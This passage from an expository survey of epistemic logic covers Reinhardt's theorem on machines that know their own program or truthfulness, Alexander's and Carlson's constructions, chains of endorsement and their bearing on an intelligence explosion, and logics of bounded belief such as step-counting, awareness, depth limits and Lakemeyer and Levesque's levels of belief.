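A bounded agent can give up closure more easily than an ideal one, since it already misses conclusions for lack of time. More time does not remove the problem, however. If we allow the agent two million steps, it may be able to prove the old s by checking that the original search fails, but there is then a new sentence about the longer search that the agent cannot believe without being wrong.

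## Machines that know their own program or their own truthfulness

Suppose we asked a machine to list everything it knows about whole numbers and about its own knowledge. The list would include sentences such as "1 + 1 = 2" and "I know that 1 + 1 = 2", and it would never end. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, the logician Samuel Alexander (2011) treats the machine as this list, so he can study what a machine can know about itself without deciding whether machines have minds.

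A knowing machine has to meet three conditions: its knowledge includes arithmetic and is closed under logic, everything it knows is true, and some program lists everything it knows. These conditions rule out a machine that is never wrong because it lists nothing, and one that lists every sentence, including the false sentence 0 = 1. The machine that lists exactly what follows from Peano arithmetic meets all three, but it does not know that its knowledge is true.

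Stewart Shapiro's epistemic arithmetic, from 1985, is a standard theory of such machines. Its language is that of Peano arithmetic with the operator K added, and its axioms are these:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Kφ, if φ is logically valid | The machine knows every logical truth |
| Distribution | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | If the machine knows an implication and its antecedent, it knows the consequent |
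| Factivity | Kφ → φ | What the machine knows is true |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | If the machine knows something, it knows that it knows it |
| Arithmetic | The axioms of Peano arithmetic | The usual laws of whole numbers, with induction extended to formulas that contain K |
| Knowledge of the axioms | Kφ, if φ is any axiom in this table | The machine knows all of the above |

The last row takes the place of necessitation. It also gives the machine knowledge of its own truthfulness, K(Kφ → φ), for each sentence φ separately. The language has no single sentence that means "everything I know is true". The machine might also know that it is program e, where e is the program's code number. This is written K(Kφ ↔ program e lists φ), for each φ.

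### Reinhardt's theorem

William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that no knowing machine can know both that its knowledge is true and which program it is. Alexander gives a short proof. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence s that arithmetic proves equivalent to "program e never lists s". Suppose that the machine is program e. Then:

1. s ↔ program e never lists s (arithmetic)
2. Ks ↔ program e lists s (the machine is program e)
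3. Ks ↔ ¬s (from lines 1 and 2)
4. Ks → s (factivity)
5. s (from lines 3 and 4, since if s were false, the machine would know s, and s would be true)

We have shown that s is true and that the machine does not know it, which is not yet a contradiction. But if the machine knows lines 1, 2 and 4, then by the same reasoning it knows s, because its knowledge is closed under logic. By line 3, s is then false, which contradicts line 5.

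Like the proof of Montague's theorem, this proof uses no introspection principle. Montague's theorem treats knowledge as a predicate of code numbers, whereas K here is an operator, so the diagonal lemma cannot be applied to K directly. But the lemma does give self-referential sentences about what program e lists, and line 2 turns these into sentences about K. A machine that learns which program it is therefore also acquires the self-referential sentences that treating knowledge as an operator was meant to rule out.

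J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are not machines. Reinhardt's theorem supports the weaker conclusion that some program might list everything an ideal mathematician could know, provided she does not know which program it is or does not know that everything on the list is true.

### A machine that knows it is truthful

We want to describe a machine that knows exactly what follows from epistemic arithmetic. To show that this machine is truthful, we have to show that the axioms are true when K means "follows from these axioms". But one of the axioms is factivity, which under this reading means that whatever follows from the axioms is true. The argument therefore looks circular.

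Shapiro found a way around this, which Timothy Carlson and then Alexander simplified. The method counts Kφ as true when φ follows from the axioms and is also true. This is not circular, because φ is simpler than Kφ and we can settle its truth first. Factivity holds by definition, and one can check that the other axioms hold too, so everything that follows from the axioms is true. The requirement that φ be true therefore excludes nothing, and K means "follows from the axioms".

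Epistemic arithmetic proves Kφ → φ for every φ, and K applies to exactly the sentences that epistemic arithmetic proves. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, which allows a theory to prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when it proves φ. Löb's theorem concerns the provability predicate, which spells out the theory's axioms and rules, and epistemic arithmetic does not prove that Kφ is equivalent to "φ is provable". The machine therefore knows that its knowledge is true without knowing that its knowledge consists of the theorems of epistemic arithmetic.

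Reinhardt asked whether a machine like this could at least know that it is some machine. This is weaker than knowing which one, just as knowing that somebody stole the car is weaker than knowing who did. If φ(x) is a formula about a number x, and Wₑ is the set of numbers that program e lists, the two claims are:

- K∃e∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ): the machine knows that some program lists the numbers for which it knows φ.
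- ∃eK∀x(Kφ(x) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ): there is a particular program that the machine knows to list those numbers.

For example, φ(x) might be "program x runs forever". Reinhardt called the weaker claim the strong mechanistic thesis and conjectured that a machine could know this thesis while knowing itself to be truthful.

Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. Shapiro's method does not settle the conjecture, because the method counts Kφ(x) as true only when φ(x) is true. A program can list everything that follows from the axioms, but we cannot say that a program lists the true consequences until we have shown that all the consequences are true. To show that, we would already need the new axiom to be true.

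Carlson instead replaced K with many operators, each for what the machine knows by a particular time (Alexander, 2013, *Fast-collapsing theories*). The times are ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and eventually ω·2, ω·3 and beyond. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so one can prove statements about them by induction, as with the whole numbers.

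At each time, the machine can call true only what it knew at earlier times. Such a statement is true if all its earlier knowledge is true, which removes the circularity. Carlson then had to erase the times to get back to a single K. He could do so because he showed that the machine's knowledge "collapses" at multiples of a large ordinal called ε₀, meaning that a sentence that mentions only times before one of these multiples is known at that multiple exactly when it is known at the next.

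Alexander proves a weaker version with much smaller ordinals, but his version drops positive introspection and some of the machine's knowledge of distribution. It also helps explain why knowing that one is some machine is safer than knowing which. He shows that a truthful machine can learn that it is truthful, and remain truthful, if the rest of its knowledge is "generic". Roughly, this means that its axioms stay true when we add others, as long as a program can still list all the axioms. For example, "Some program lists what I know" stays true when the machine learns something new, but "Program 17 lists what I know" becomes false if the machine learns something that program 17 does not list.

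### A machine that knows which program it is

Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is. The construction begins with a supply of candidates:

1. For each number n, let A(n) be the axioms of epistemic arithmetic without factivity, together with "I know exactly the sentences that program n lists". A(n) also includes the statement that the machine knows each of these axioms.
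2. Let f be a mechanical procedure that turns n into a program, f(n), that lists everything that follows from A(n).
3. Find a number n for which program n and program f(n) list the same sentences.
4. Let the machine know exactly what follows from A(n), for that n.

For most numbers, step 3 fails and A(n) describes the wrong program. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that it succeeds for at least one. The proof shows how a program can contain a description of itself:

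- For any program x, let d(x) be the program that runs x on x's own text, treats the output as the text of another program, and runs that program.
- Let v be the program that outputs f(d(x)) when we give it the text of x.
- Let n be d(v). It runs v on v's own text, which outputs f(d(v)). Since d(v) is n, this is the text of f(n), which n then runs.

So program n lists whatever f(n) lists. It contains the text of v, from which it can rebuild its own entire text, so it does not have to observe itself running. The proof of the diagonal lemma uses the same trick, filling the blank in a formula with the formula's own number.

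The machine's description of itself is true because of how we chose n. The other axioms in A(n) are also true, so everything that follows from the axioms is true, and the machine is factive. But factivity is not among its axioms, and Reinhardt's theorem shows that we could not add it to what the machine knows.

The machine also has positive introspection, and it knows that it does. Because it knows its program, it can prove that K is equivalent to a statement of arithmetic about what that program lists, so Löb's theorem applies to K. It therefore knows Kφ → φ only for sentences φ that it already knows, and there is no sentence that it knows it does not know. Carlson's machine, by contrast, knows that if it knew 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 would be true, so it can conclude that it does not know 0 = 1.

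| | Carlson's machine | The machine that knows its program |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it knows is true | Yes | Yes |
| It knows this, for each sentence | Yes | No |
| It knows that some program lists its knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| It knows which program | No | Yes |
| It knows that it does not know 0 = 1 | Yes | No |

Neither machine has negative introspection in general, because no program can decide what follows from the machine's axioms. The same is true of the earlier agent that believes whatever it can prove.

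### Restricting necessitation

A theorist describing the machine that knows its program will want to use factivity, since it is true of the machine. With unrestricted necessitation, the machine would then know factivity too, and the description would be inconsistent. Alexander points out that one can easily assume the machine knows factivity without noticing. If a list of axioms states factivity before "the machine knows all of the above", the machine knows that it is truthful, but it need not know this if factivity comes afterward.

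Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, builds the distinction into the logic using a restriction from Melvin Fitting. Axioms are either global, meaning the agent fully accepts them, or local, meaning they are true but the agent may not know them. The theorist may infer Kφ from φ only if the proof of φ uses no local axioms.

If factivity is local, the theorist can still prove s in five lines, but cannot infer Ks, because line 4 uses factivity. This restriction also blocks the paradox of the knower. Alexander proves that S4 is consistent with arithmetic, even when knowledge is a predicate, if factivity is local. The sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" is then true, so the agent does not know it.

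John Myhill proposed a different restriction in 1960, which applies necessitation only to sentences of pure arithmetic. Suppose a theorist wants to describe someone who knows only what Peano arithmetic proves, and let g be a true sentence of arithmetic that Peano arithmetic does not prove. The theorist accepts both g and ¬Kg. Myhill's rule allows the step from g to Kg, because g is purely arithmetical, and Kg contradicts ¬Kg. Alexander's rule does not allow this step, because g is a local axiom. Whether necessitation should apply to a sentence depends on which assumptions the theorist used to prove it, not on its subject.

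Alexander uses a distinction that Gödel drew in 1951 to answer the objection that an agent must know Kφ → φ to understand what knowledge is, since only truths can be known. A mathematician might be convinced by experience that her mathematics is sound without being able to prove this mathematically. The objection also offers limited help, because by Reinhardt's theorem a knowing machine cannot have both factivity and "what I know is what program n lists", whichever way K is read. If K means "knows" in the ordinary sense, an agent can easily accept factivity, but the claim about program n is substantial, since it implies that the program makes no mistakes. If K simply means "program n lists", that claim is trivial, and factivity is the substantial one.

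### Chains of endorsement

Reinhardt's theorem allows one machine to know the program and the truthfulness of another. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, says that agent A "totally endorses" agent B if it meets two conditions:

- For every formula φ, A knows that if B knows φ, then φ is true.
- For every formula φ(x), there is a particular program that A knows to list exactly the numbers x for which B knows φ(x).

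In these terms, Reinhardt showed that no agent totally endorses itself. Alexander proves that there is also no infinite sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next. He assumes that the agents' knowledge is true, closed under logical deduction and listable by a program, and that the agents know one rule about ordinals.

The rule depends on using programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, if everything a program prints stands for an ordinal, the program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. The agents need to know only that such a program stands for some ordinal.

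Say that an agent recognises a program if it knows that the program stands for an ordinal. The agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it recognises. Suppose that A totally endorses B:

1. A knows that a certain program, n, prints exactly the programs that B recognises.
2. A knows that every program B recognises does stand for an ordinal.
3. So A knows that everything n prints stands for an ordinal.
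4. By the rule, A knows that n stands for an ordinal.

A recognises n, and the ordinal for n is greater than that of any program B recognises, so A's level is higher than B's. If each agent in an infinite sequence totally endorsed the next, their levels would decrease forever, which is impossible for ordinals.

The direction of the sequence matters. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) constructs an infinite sequence of true theories in which each states that all the earlier ones are true and gives their exact programs. He also shows that the 2019 result depends on the agents having a word for ordinals. If their language contains only arithmetic and the knowledge operators, there are infinite sequences in which each agent endorses the next. The proof is indirect and gives no example. Endorsement also covers less in that language, because an agent need not vouch for anything another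 agent says about ordinals.

### From ideal agents to real ones

Alexander uses his theorem to cast doubt on an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. A designer presumably knows the program of the machine it designs and wants it to believe only truths. If the designer totally endorses the new machine, the new machine has a lower level than the designer, so a sequence of such designs must end.

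The argument is weakest where it moves from a designer wanting a machine to be truthful to the designer knowing that it is. A designer could add a true axiom that it cannot prove. The machine would then be truthful, but the designer would not endorse it, and the theorem would not limit the machine's level. (Whether a designer should build a successor that it cannot fully trust is a separate problem.) Alexander mentions another exception: two machines could each write part of a third and keep their part secret, so that neither knows the whole program.

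An agent's level also leaves out most of what people want from a more intelligent machine, because it depends only on what the agent would list given unlimited time. A machine that finds a proof in a second can have the same level as one that takes a century. A designer could therefore make its successors ever faster without raising their level.

To connect his agents with real systems, Alexander imagines ordering a system to state every fact it knows in a certain formal language, then cutting it off from all outside input. He accepts that the system might say nothing, state something false, or fail to draw a conclusion because its memory is limited. The theorems do not apply in any of these cases. Existing AI systems make mistakes and miss conclusions, so they are not knowing machines, even when they have access to their own source code.

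A system with limited time could accept both that it is program e and that it lists only truths, as long as it never combined the two. But Reinhardt's argument is only five lines long, so a system could find it in limited time. If the system then relied on its own truthfulness and added s to its list, s would be false, because program e would have listed it.

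## Bounded agents that draw only some conclusions

Suppose an agent believes p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on up to p₉₉₉ → p₁₀₀₀. It can derive p₂ with one use of modus ponens, and an agent that failed to do so would hardly count as rational. Each later step is just as easy. But an agent that takes every such step believes p₁₀₀₀. If it also believes the axioms of propositional logic, it is logically omniscient with respect to that logic.

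Many logics of limited belief take some inference rules away from the agent. Ho Ngoc Duc objects, in the section *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance* of his 2001 doctoral thesis, that nobody can say which rules to remove. The length of a proof depends on the proof system, so having a short proof is not a fixed test of whether a tautology is obvious. Allowing only conclusions built from parts of the premises would still include some that are very hard to reach. Agents that lose too many rules miss even the most elementary conclusions, and Duc calls them "complete idiots". He proposes to leave the agent all its rules but limit how many times it can apply them.

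Artemov and Kuznets (2014) reach the same conclusion in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* by comparing two games. A program that knows the rules of tic-tac-toe can search for and find a strategy that never loses. A program that knows the rules of chess can start the same kind of search but will not finish it. Both searches consist of the same simple steps, so a model that only distinguishes easy kinds of inference from hard ones cannot explain why only the first program succeeds.

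Duc's *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* replaces distribution with a weaker principle. An agent that knows φ and φ → ψ does not automatically know ψ, but it can come to know ψ by applying modus ponens. Duc's thesis uses a more general operator that means "after some course of reasoning". Artemov and Kuznets reply that omniscience remains in another form, because the agent can know any tautology after some course of reasoning, and the logic does not distinguish reasoning that takes a second from reasoning that takes a billion years.

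### Counting the steps

Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for omniscience based on proof length. A logic avoids omniscience if, whenever "the agent knows φ" is a theorem, φ has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of that theorem, such as its square or cube. A stricter version also requires that a program can construct the proof from the theorem in polynomial time.

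S4 and the other standard logics almost certainly fail the test. By necessitation, Kφ is a theorem for every tautology φ, and it is only one symbol longer than φ. To pass, every tautology would need a proof of polynomial length, which would imply that the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal. Most complexity theorists think they are different. Restricting necessitation to the logic's axioms does not help. In S4, the agent's knowledge of every other theorem still follows by distribution and positive introspection, though with longer proofs.

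The logic that Artemov and Kuznets offer instead has a separate operator for each number of steps. Kₙφ means that n steps of reasoning are enough for the agent to know φ. Its main principles are:

- The agent knows each axiom in one step.
- If it knows φ → ψ in n steps and φ in m steps, it knows ψ in m + n + 1 steps.
- If it knows φ in n steps, it knows Kₙφ in n + 1 steps.

Suppose the agent needs one step to recall each of the 1,000 sentences in the chain from p₁ to p₁₀₀₀, and one step to make each inference. Then it knows p₂ in 3 steps, p₃ in 5, and p₁₀₀₀ in 1,999. The agent is as rational as before, since it can still make every inference, but the logic now counts the steps it needs to reach each conclusion. Artemov and Kuznets count the claim Kₙφ as n symbols longer than φ, so a claim that the agent knows a hard theorem must be long. The logic passes the weaker test if we measure a proof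 by its number of lines.

Knowing that 1,999 steps are enough does not reveal which steps to take. Artemov and Kuznets therefore replace the number with a record of how the steps fit together and which axioms they use. A program can quickly rebuild the proof from this record, so the resulting logic passes the stricter test. It is a justification logic, in which a claim to know something includes the agent's reason for it. They developed their logic because merely stating Fermat's last theorem never helped anyone know that it was true.

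In the step-counting logic, positive introspection takes one extra step, and negative introspection is not an axiom. To know that it cannot reach φ in n steps, an agent would have to consider every way of using those steps.

### Awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds

Three older approaches keep the possible worlds but add something that stops the agent from knowing everything true at all of them. Halpern and Pucella give a simple version of each.

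Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added awareness to formal models of knowledge in the 1980s. In their model, an agent knows φ if φ is true at every world it considers possible and is on a list of sentences it is aware of. An agent that is aware of p and p → q, but not of q, can know p and p → q without knowing q. The definition is still too generous if being aware of a sentence means only having thought of it, because the agent would then know any tautology as soon as it thought of it, however long the tautology was.

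Someone who is aware of p but has never considered whether she knows p lacks positive introspection. We can restore it by requiring that she be aware of Kφ whenever she is aware of φ, and that the sentences she is aware of be the same at every world she considers possible. Negative introspection is harder to restore. If she has never thought of φ, she doesn't know φ, but to know that she doesn't know it, she would have to be aware of a sentence that contains φ.

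In the algorithmic approach of Halpern, Moses and Vardi, an agent knows φ if its algorithm answers "Yes" when given φ. Possible worlds are used only to judge whether the algorithm is sound. A sound algorithm answers "Yes" only if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only if φ is false at one of them. If a sound algorithm answers "Yes" to Kp, and the agent considers at least one world possible, then Kp is true at that world, so the algorithm also answers "Yes" to p. The agent therefore never thinks it knows something it doesn't. But a sound algorithm may answer "Yes" to p and "?" to Kp, so its reports about itself can be accurate but incomplete.

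The remaining approach lets the agent consider impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. Each impossible world has a list of sentences that count as true there, and the list can contain any sentences. If the agent considers a world whose list contains p and p → q but not q, it can know p and p → q without knowing q. If Kp is also missing from the list, the agent can know p without knowing that it knows p.

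For any finite collection of sentences, each of these approaches can describe an agent that knows exactly those sentences. Halpern and Pucella point out that this is no longer true if the agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible. With awareness or impossible worlds, such an agent cannot know both p and ¬p, because no ordinary world makes both true, though an algorithm can still answer "Yes" to both. Artemov and Kuznets object to all three approaches because each either allows or blocks a piece of knowledge without measuring how hard it would be to obtain. Theorists can add conditions that make the agent more rational, but it then usually either becomes omniscient again or remains too irrational.

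### Limits on depth, effort and time

Other logics limit a particular kind of reasoning. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how many layers of knowledge an agent can think about. The sentence p has depth 0, "Ben knows p" has depth 1, and "Ann knows that Ben knows p" has depth 2. Each agent has a maximum depth, and it knows a sentence if the sentence is no deeper than that maximum and is true at every world the agent considers possible.

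The muddy children puzzle shows why depth matters. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows if she is muddy. If two children are muddy, each of them sees one muddy forehead and reasons that if she were clean, the other muddy child would see no mud and would answer at once. When the other child does not answer, she knows that she is muddy too. This requires her to reason about what the other child knows. Arthaud and Rinard prove that with k muddy children, a child can solve the puzzle only if she has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that she does.

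These depth-bounded agents have negative introspection whenever they have one layer of depth to spare. Positive introspection requires more, because an agent may be unsure of its own depth. If it thinks it might be too shallow to know φ, it cannot be sure that it knows φ. It follows only that the agent knows "if I am deep enough for φ, then I know φ". This reverses the usual order, in which negative introspection is the more demanding of the two. The limit on depth does not restrict ordinary inference, however. Even an agent of depth 0 knows every propositional tautology, so it can factor a 600-digit number as easily as a fully omniscient agent can.

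In *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Solaki gives the agent a limited capacity, and each inference rule uses up a set amount of it. In Solaki's example, Alice has two cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. She knows that any card with an even number is red on the other side. One card shows an 8, so she can infer by modus ponens that its other side is red. The other shows brown, so she can infer by modus tollens (from φ → ψ and ¬ψ, infer ¬φ) that its number is not even. Experiments suggest that people find modus tollens harder. If modus ponens uses 2 units of capacity, modus tollens uses 5 and Alice has 6, she can draw either conclusion but not both.

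Before Alice reasons, she considers an impossible world where the brown card has an even number. When she applies modus tollens, she rules out that world because the conclusion contradicts what is true there. Solaki treats introspection in the same way. Going from "I know φ" to "I know that I know φ" is another reasoning step that uses some of the agent's capacity, and so is adding each further layer. An agent with enough capacity can always add one more layer, but no agent has all the layers at once.

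Vilks (1999), in *A Logic for Changing Beliefs with Applications to Reasoning about Choice*, makes introspection take time. The agent has a set of beliefs at each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on, and never forgets a belief. Its beliefs at each moment are closed under propositional logic, so it is not bounded in that respect. But it learns what it believed and did not believe at one moment only at the next moment.

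Vilks uses the delay to solve a problem about choice. Suppose an agent must take exactly one of two actions, and prefers the first. It regards each action as possible, meaning that it does not believe it won't take that action. It also believes that it is rational, in the sense that if it regards both actions as possible, it will take the one it prefers. With immediate negative introspection, the agent believes that it regards both as possible, so it concludes that it will take the first action and won't take the second. But then it does not regard the second as possible, which contradicts the assumption that it regards both as possible.

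The delay removes the contradiction. At moment 0 the agent regards both actions as possible. At moment 1 it believes that it won't take the second action and that it did not yet believe this at moment 0. Giving up negative introspection altogether would be less effective, because Vilks shows that the contradiction returns if the agent knows that it regards both actions as possible, however it came to know this.

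The table compares what these models do to closure and to introspection.

| Model | Closure under logic | Positive introspection | Negative introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-counting | With enough steps | One extra step | No axiom for it |
| Awareness | Only for conclusions the agent is aware of | If the agent is aware of its knowledge | Usually fails for sentences the agent is not aware of |
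| Algorithmic knowledge | Depends on the algorithm | Depends on the algorithm | Depends on the algorithm |
| Impossible worlds | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Limited depth | Complete, up to the agent's depth | Requires spare depth and may require knowledge of one's depth | Requires spare depth |
| Costly rules | As far as capacity allows | One costly step per layer | One costly step per layer |
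| Delayed introspection | Complete for propositional logic | One moment later | One moment later |

### Levels of belief

*A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2026) combines a limit on ordinary inference with both kinds of introspection. The agent starts with a knowledge base, a finite list of sentences. Bₖφ means that the agent believes φ at level k, where k measures how much inference it has done.

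The worlds in their logic give each basic sentence one of three values: 1 for true, 0 for false, and * for both. The third value represents an agent that has not yet combined its information, and does not mean that reality could be contradictory. A world supports p if p has the value 1 or *, and supports ¬p if p has the value 0 or *. It supports "φ or ψ" if it supports at least one of them, and "φ and ψ" if it supports both. The agent starts with the set of all worlds that support everything in its knowledge base. At level 0, it believes the sentences that every world in this set supports.

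Suppose a knowledge base contains "p or q" and "not p or q", which together imply q. There are nine ways to give values to p and q, and seven of them support both sentences. In six of these, q has the value 1 or *, so the world supports q. In the seventh, p is * and q is 0. That world supports both sentences because it supports both p and not p, but it does not support q. So the agent does not believe q at level 0.

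To go up a level, the agent removes worlds that depend on some sentence being both true and false. Say that a world excludes p if p has the value 0, and excludes ¬p if p has the value 1. Given the agent's current set, the rule for removing a world w is as follows:

1. List everything that w excludes.
2. Find all the worlds in the set that exclude at least those things.
3. If some basic sentence has the value * at every one of them, remove w.

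The world where p is * and q is 0 excludes only q. The agent removes this world because no other world in the set excludes q and p has the value * there. In other words, q could be false only if p were both true and false. The rule keeps the other six worlds, which all support q, so the agent believes q at level 1. Applying the rule again gives the set for level 2, and so on. The rule never removes an ordinary world, where no sentence has the value *, so everything the agent comes to believe follows from its knowledge base.

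Removing worlds has the same effect as resolution, a well-known proof method. Resolution works on clauses, which are sentences that join basic sentences and their negations with "or", such as "p or not q or r". From "p or X" and "not p or Y" it derives "X or Y", where X and Y are the rest of each clause. In one round, we apply this rule to every pair of clauses we have. Lakemeyer and Levesque proved that the worlds left at level k are exactly those that support every clause obtainable in k rounds. In an example from their earlier paper, *A First-Order Logic of Limited Belief Based on Possible Worlds* (2020), the knowledge base contains "p or q", "not p or r" and "not q or r". The agent believes "q or r" at level 1 and r at level 2.

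Since each round combines all the available clauses, beliefs grow faster than in a logic that counts single steps. In the chain from p₁ to p₁₀₀₀, the first round joins neighbouring sentences in pairs, the second joins the pairs into groups of up to four, and ten rounds can join up to 1,024 sentences. The agent therefore believes p₁₀₀₀ at level 10 but not at level 9. The agent believes each consequence of the knowledge base at some level and continues to believe it at every higher level.

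The agent also believes every tautology at level 0, because every three-valued world supports all of them. One of these tautologies is (p ∧ (p → q)) → q. An agent whose knowledge base contains p and p → q believes both of them and this tautology at level 0, but does not believe q until level 1. So the logic limits how far the agent's beliefs are closed under modus ponens, but not its belief in logical truths.

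### Beliefs about levels of belief

When an agent at level k considers whether it believes φ at level j, Lakemeyer and Levesque distinguish two cases:

- If j is no higher than k, the agent has already worked out its set of worlds for level j. It looks at that set and sees whether every world in it supports φ.
- If j is higher than k, the agent has not worked out that set. It can assume only that the set will be some part of its current one. It believes Bⱼφ if every world in every possible part supports φ. It believes ¬Bⱼφ if every possible part contains a world that does not support φ.

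One possible part is the empty set, which contains no worlds, so nothing can meet the condition for believing ¬Bⱼφ. An agent therefore never believes that it will fail to believe something at a higher level. The table applies these rules to the knowledge base containing "p or q" and "not p or q".

| Sentence | Does the agent believe it at level 0? | Does the agent believe it at level 1? |
|---|---|---|
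| q | No | Yes |
| ¬B₀q ("I do not believe q at level 0") | Yes | Yes |
| B₁q ("I believe q at level 1") | No | Yes |
| ¬B₁q ("I do not believe q at level 1") | No | No |
| B₁q or ¬B₁q | No | Yes |

At level 0, the agent knows that it has not yet concluded q, and has no belief about whether it will conclude q at level 1. This is sensible, because it can find out only by doing the level 1 reasoning. In Lakemeyer and Levesque's 2013 logic, an agent knew at level 0 whether it would believe a sentence at level 8, which they now consider much too strong.

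The last row of the table is harder to defend. The agent believes "p or not p" for every basic sentence p, but it does not believe at level 0 that it either will or will not believe q at level 1. Lakemeyer and Levesque call this perhaps the most surprising of their examples, and explain that the agent is oblivious to its beliefs at higher levels and treats the two occurrences of B₁q as unrelated sentences. But the agent could recognise that one of the two alternatives must hold without doing any level 1 reasoning, so a lack of effort does not explain this failure.

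Their main results about introspection hold for every level k and every sentence φ, including sentences about the agent's own beliefs:

- If the agent believes φ at level k, it believes at level k that it does, and conversely.
- If it does not believe φ at level k, it believes at level k that it does not. The converse also holds, unless the agent has no worlds left at level k and so believes everything.
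- If it believes φ at level k, it believes at level k that it will believe φ at every higher level.

Introspection holds here, as in the simple KD45 models, because whether the agent believes φ at level k depends only on one set of worlds. An agent that has not drawn all its conclusions can therefore still know exactly which beliefs it has reached with its effort so far.

The level numbers also keep this self-knowledge true as the agent draws more conclusions. For example, "I do not believe q at level 0" remains true when the agent reaches level 1 and believes q. Vilks uses moments of time for the same purpose.

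Unlike Vilks, Solaki, and Artemov and Kuznets, Lakemeyer and Levesque count introspection as requiring no effort. If the agent believes φ at some level, then at the same level it believes that it believes φ, and believes that it believes that it believes φ. This is because levels count rounds of resolution, not the time it takes to answer a question about beliefs. That time still matters in a real system, so they also had to show that the agent can answer such questions efficiently.

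### How hard the agent's beliefs are to compute

Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that, for a fixed level k and a sentence of fixed length, a program can decide in time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base whether the agent believes the sentence at level k. The knowledge base must be a list of clauses that do not mention the agent's beliefs, though the sentence may mention them freely.

The method removes one belief operator at a time. Suppose we want to know whether the agent, at level 1, believes "q, and I did not believe q at level 0". We first check whether the agent believes q at level 0. It does not, so we replace B₀q with a sentence that is always false. This leaves "q and not false", which contains no belief operator, and one round of resolution shows that the agent believes it. Now suppose we want to know whether the agent believes B₁q at level 0. We can't settle B₁q with the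 effort allowed, so we replace it with a new basic sentence r. Since the knowledge base contains no information about r, the agent believes neither r nor ¬r.

The computation can grow quickly with either of the fixed quantities, the number of rounds of resolution and the length of the question. One round can produce a new clause from each pair of old ones, so in the worst case the number of clauses roughly squares with each round. After five rounds the bound is about the 32nd power of the original number, which is polynomial but useless as a practical guarantee. The length of the question matters because the agent believes every tautology at level 0, including the enormous ones that describe the factors of large numbers. The theorem guarantees only that short questions remain manageable as the knowledge base grows, not that a program can recognise those enormous tautologies quickly.

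An agent in this logic also never rules out coming to believe a contradiction at some higher level. This seems too cautious if we have assured the agent that its knowledge base is consistent. Lakemeyer and Levesque examine a second version of the logic, in which the agent's set of worlds, and every subset of it that the agent considers when thinking about higher levels, must contain at least one ordinary world. Both kinds of introspection still hold.

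But the new assumption gives the agent too much knowledge. Every part that the agent considers must now contain an ordinary world that supports the knowledge base. If the knowledge base implies ψ, then ψ is true at that world, so the world does not support ¬ψ. The agent therefore already believes at level 0 that it will not believe ¬ψ at level 1. The converse also holds, so at level 0 the agent has this belief about exactly the sentences that follow from its knowledge base. In the example, it does not yet believe q, but it is already certain that it will not believe ¬q at level 1.

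Deciding what the agent believes about itself at level 0 would be as hard as deciding what follows from its knowledge base, a co-NP-complete problem with no known efficient solution. Lakemeyer and Levesque keep the original version for this reason. By Gödel's theorem, an agent that believes whatever it can prove cannot consistently believe in its own consistency. The agent here could do so without contradiction, but that would take too much computation. It can still have a more modest belief. If it believes no contradiction at level k, then by negative introspection it believes at level k that it believes none at that level.

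### Why the impossibility results do not apply

Suppose an agent believes whatever follows from its knowledge of arithmetic, and a program can list its beliefs. If the agent is consistent, it cannot have negative introspection. The argument relies on the fact that a search for a proof in arithmetic may never end. Lakemeyer and Levesque's logic contains only basic sentences, "and", "or", "not" and operators for belief, so it cannot express arithmetic. At each level, the agent's search also stops after a fixed number of rounds, just as the earlier agent's search stopped after a million steps.

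The conflict between introspection and self-reference does not require arithmetic or omniscience. It would arise here if the agent believed, at level 0, that some basic sentence s was equivalent to ¬B₀s. Every world in its set would have to support both "s or B₀s" and "not s, or not B₀s". We can work out what would follow:

1. Suppose the agent does not believe s at level 0. Then no world supports B₀s, so every world must support s. But then the agent does believe s at level 0.
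2. So the agent believes s at level 0, and no world supports ¬B₀s. Every world must therefore support ¬s as well.
3. So s has the value * at every world, and the agent believes both s and ¬s at level 0.
4. The next round of elimination removes every world, so the agent believes everything at level 1.

This conflict remains despite the limits on inference, but they delay its worst effects, because at level 0 the agent can believe s and ¬s without believing every other sentence. A consistent knowledge base that doesn't mention the agent's beliefs cannot produce the equivalence. At least one ordinary world supports such a knowledge base, and s does not have the value * there. The operators cannot produce the equivalence either, because a sentence such as ¬B₀s is always longer than the sentence s inside it, so no sentence can contain a statement about itself.

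Under these restrictions, the agent's knowledge base cannot refer to the agent's own beliefs. Lakemeyer and Levesque note that such references can be useful for representing defaults. For example, a travel assistant might have the rule "if I do not believe that a train is cancelled, it is running". Their agent can work out that it does not believe the train is cancelled, but it cannot have the rule in its knowledge base.

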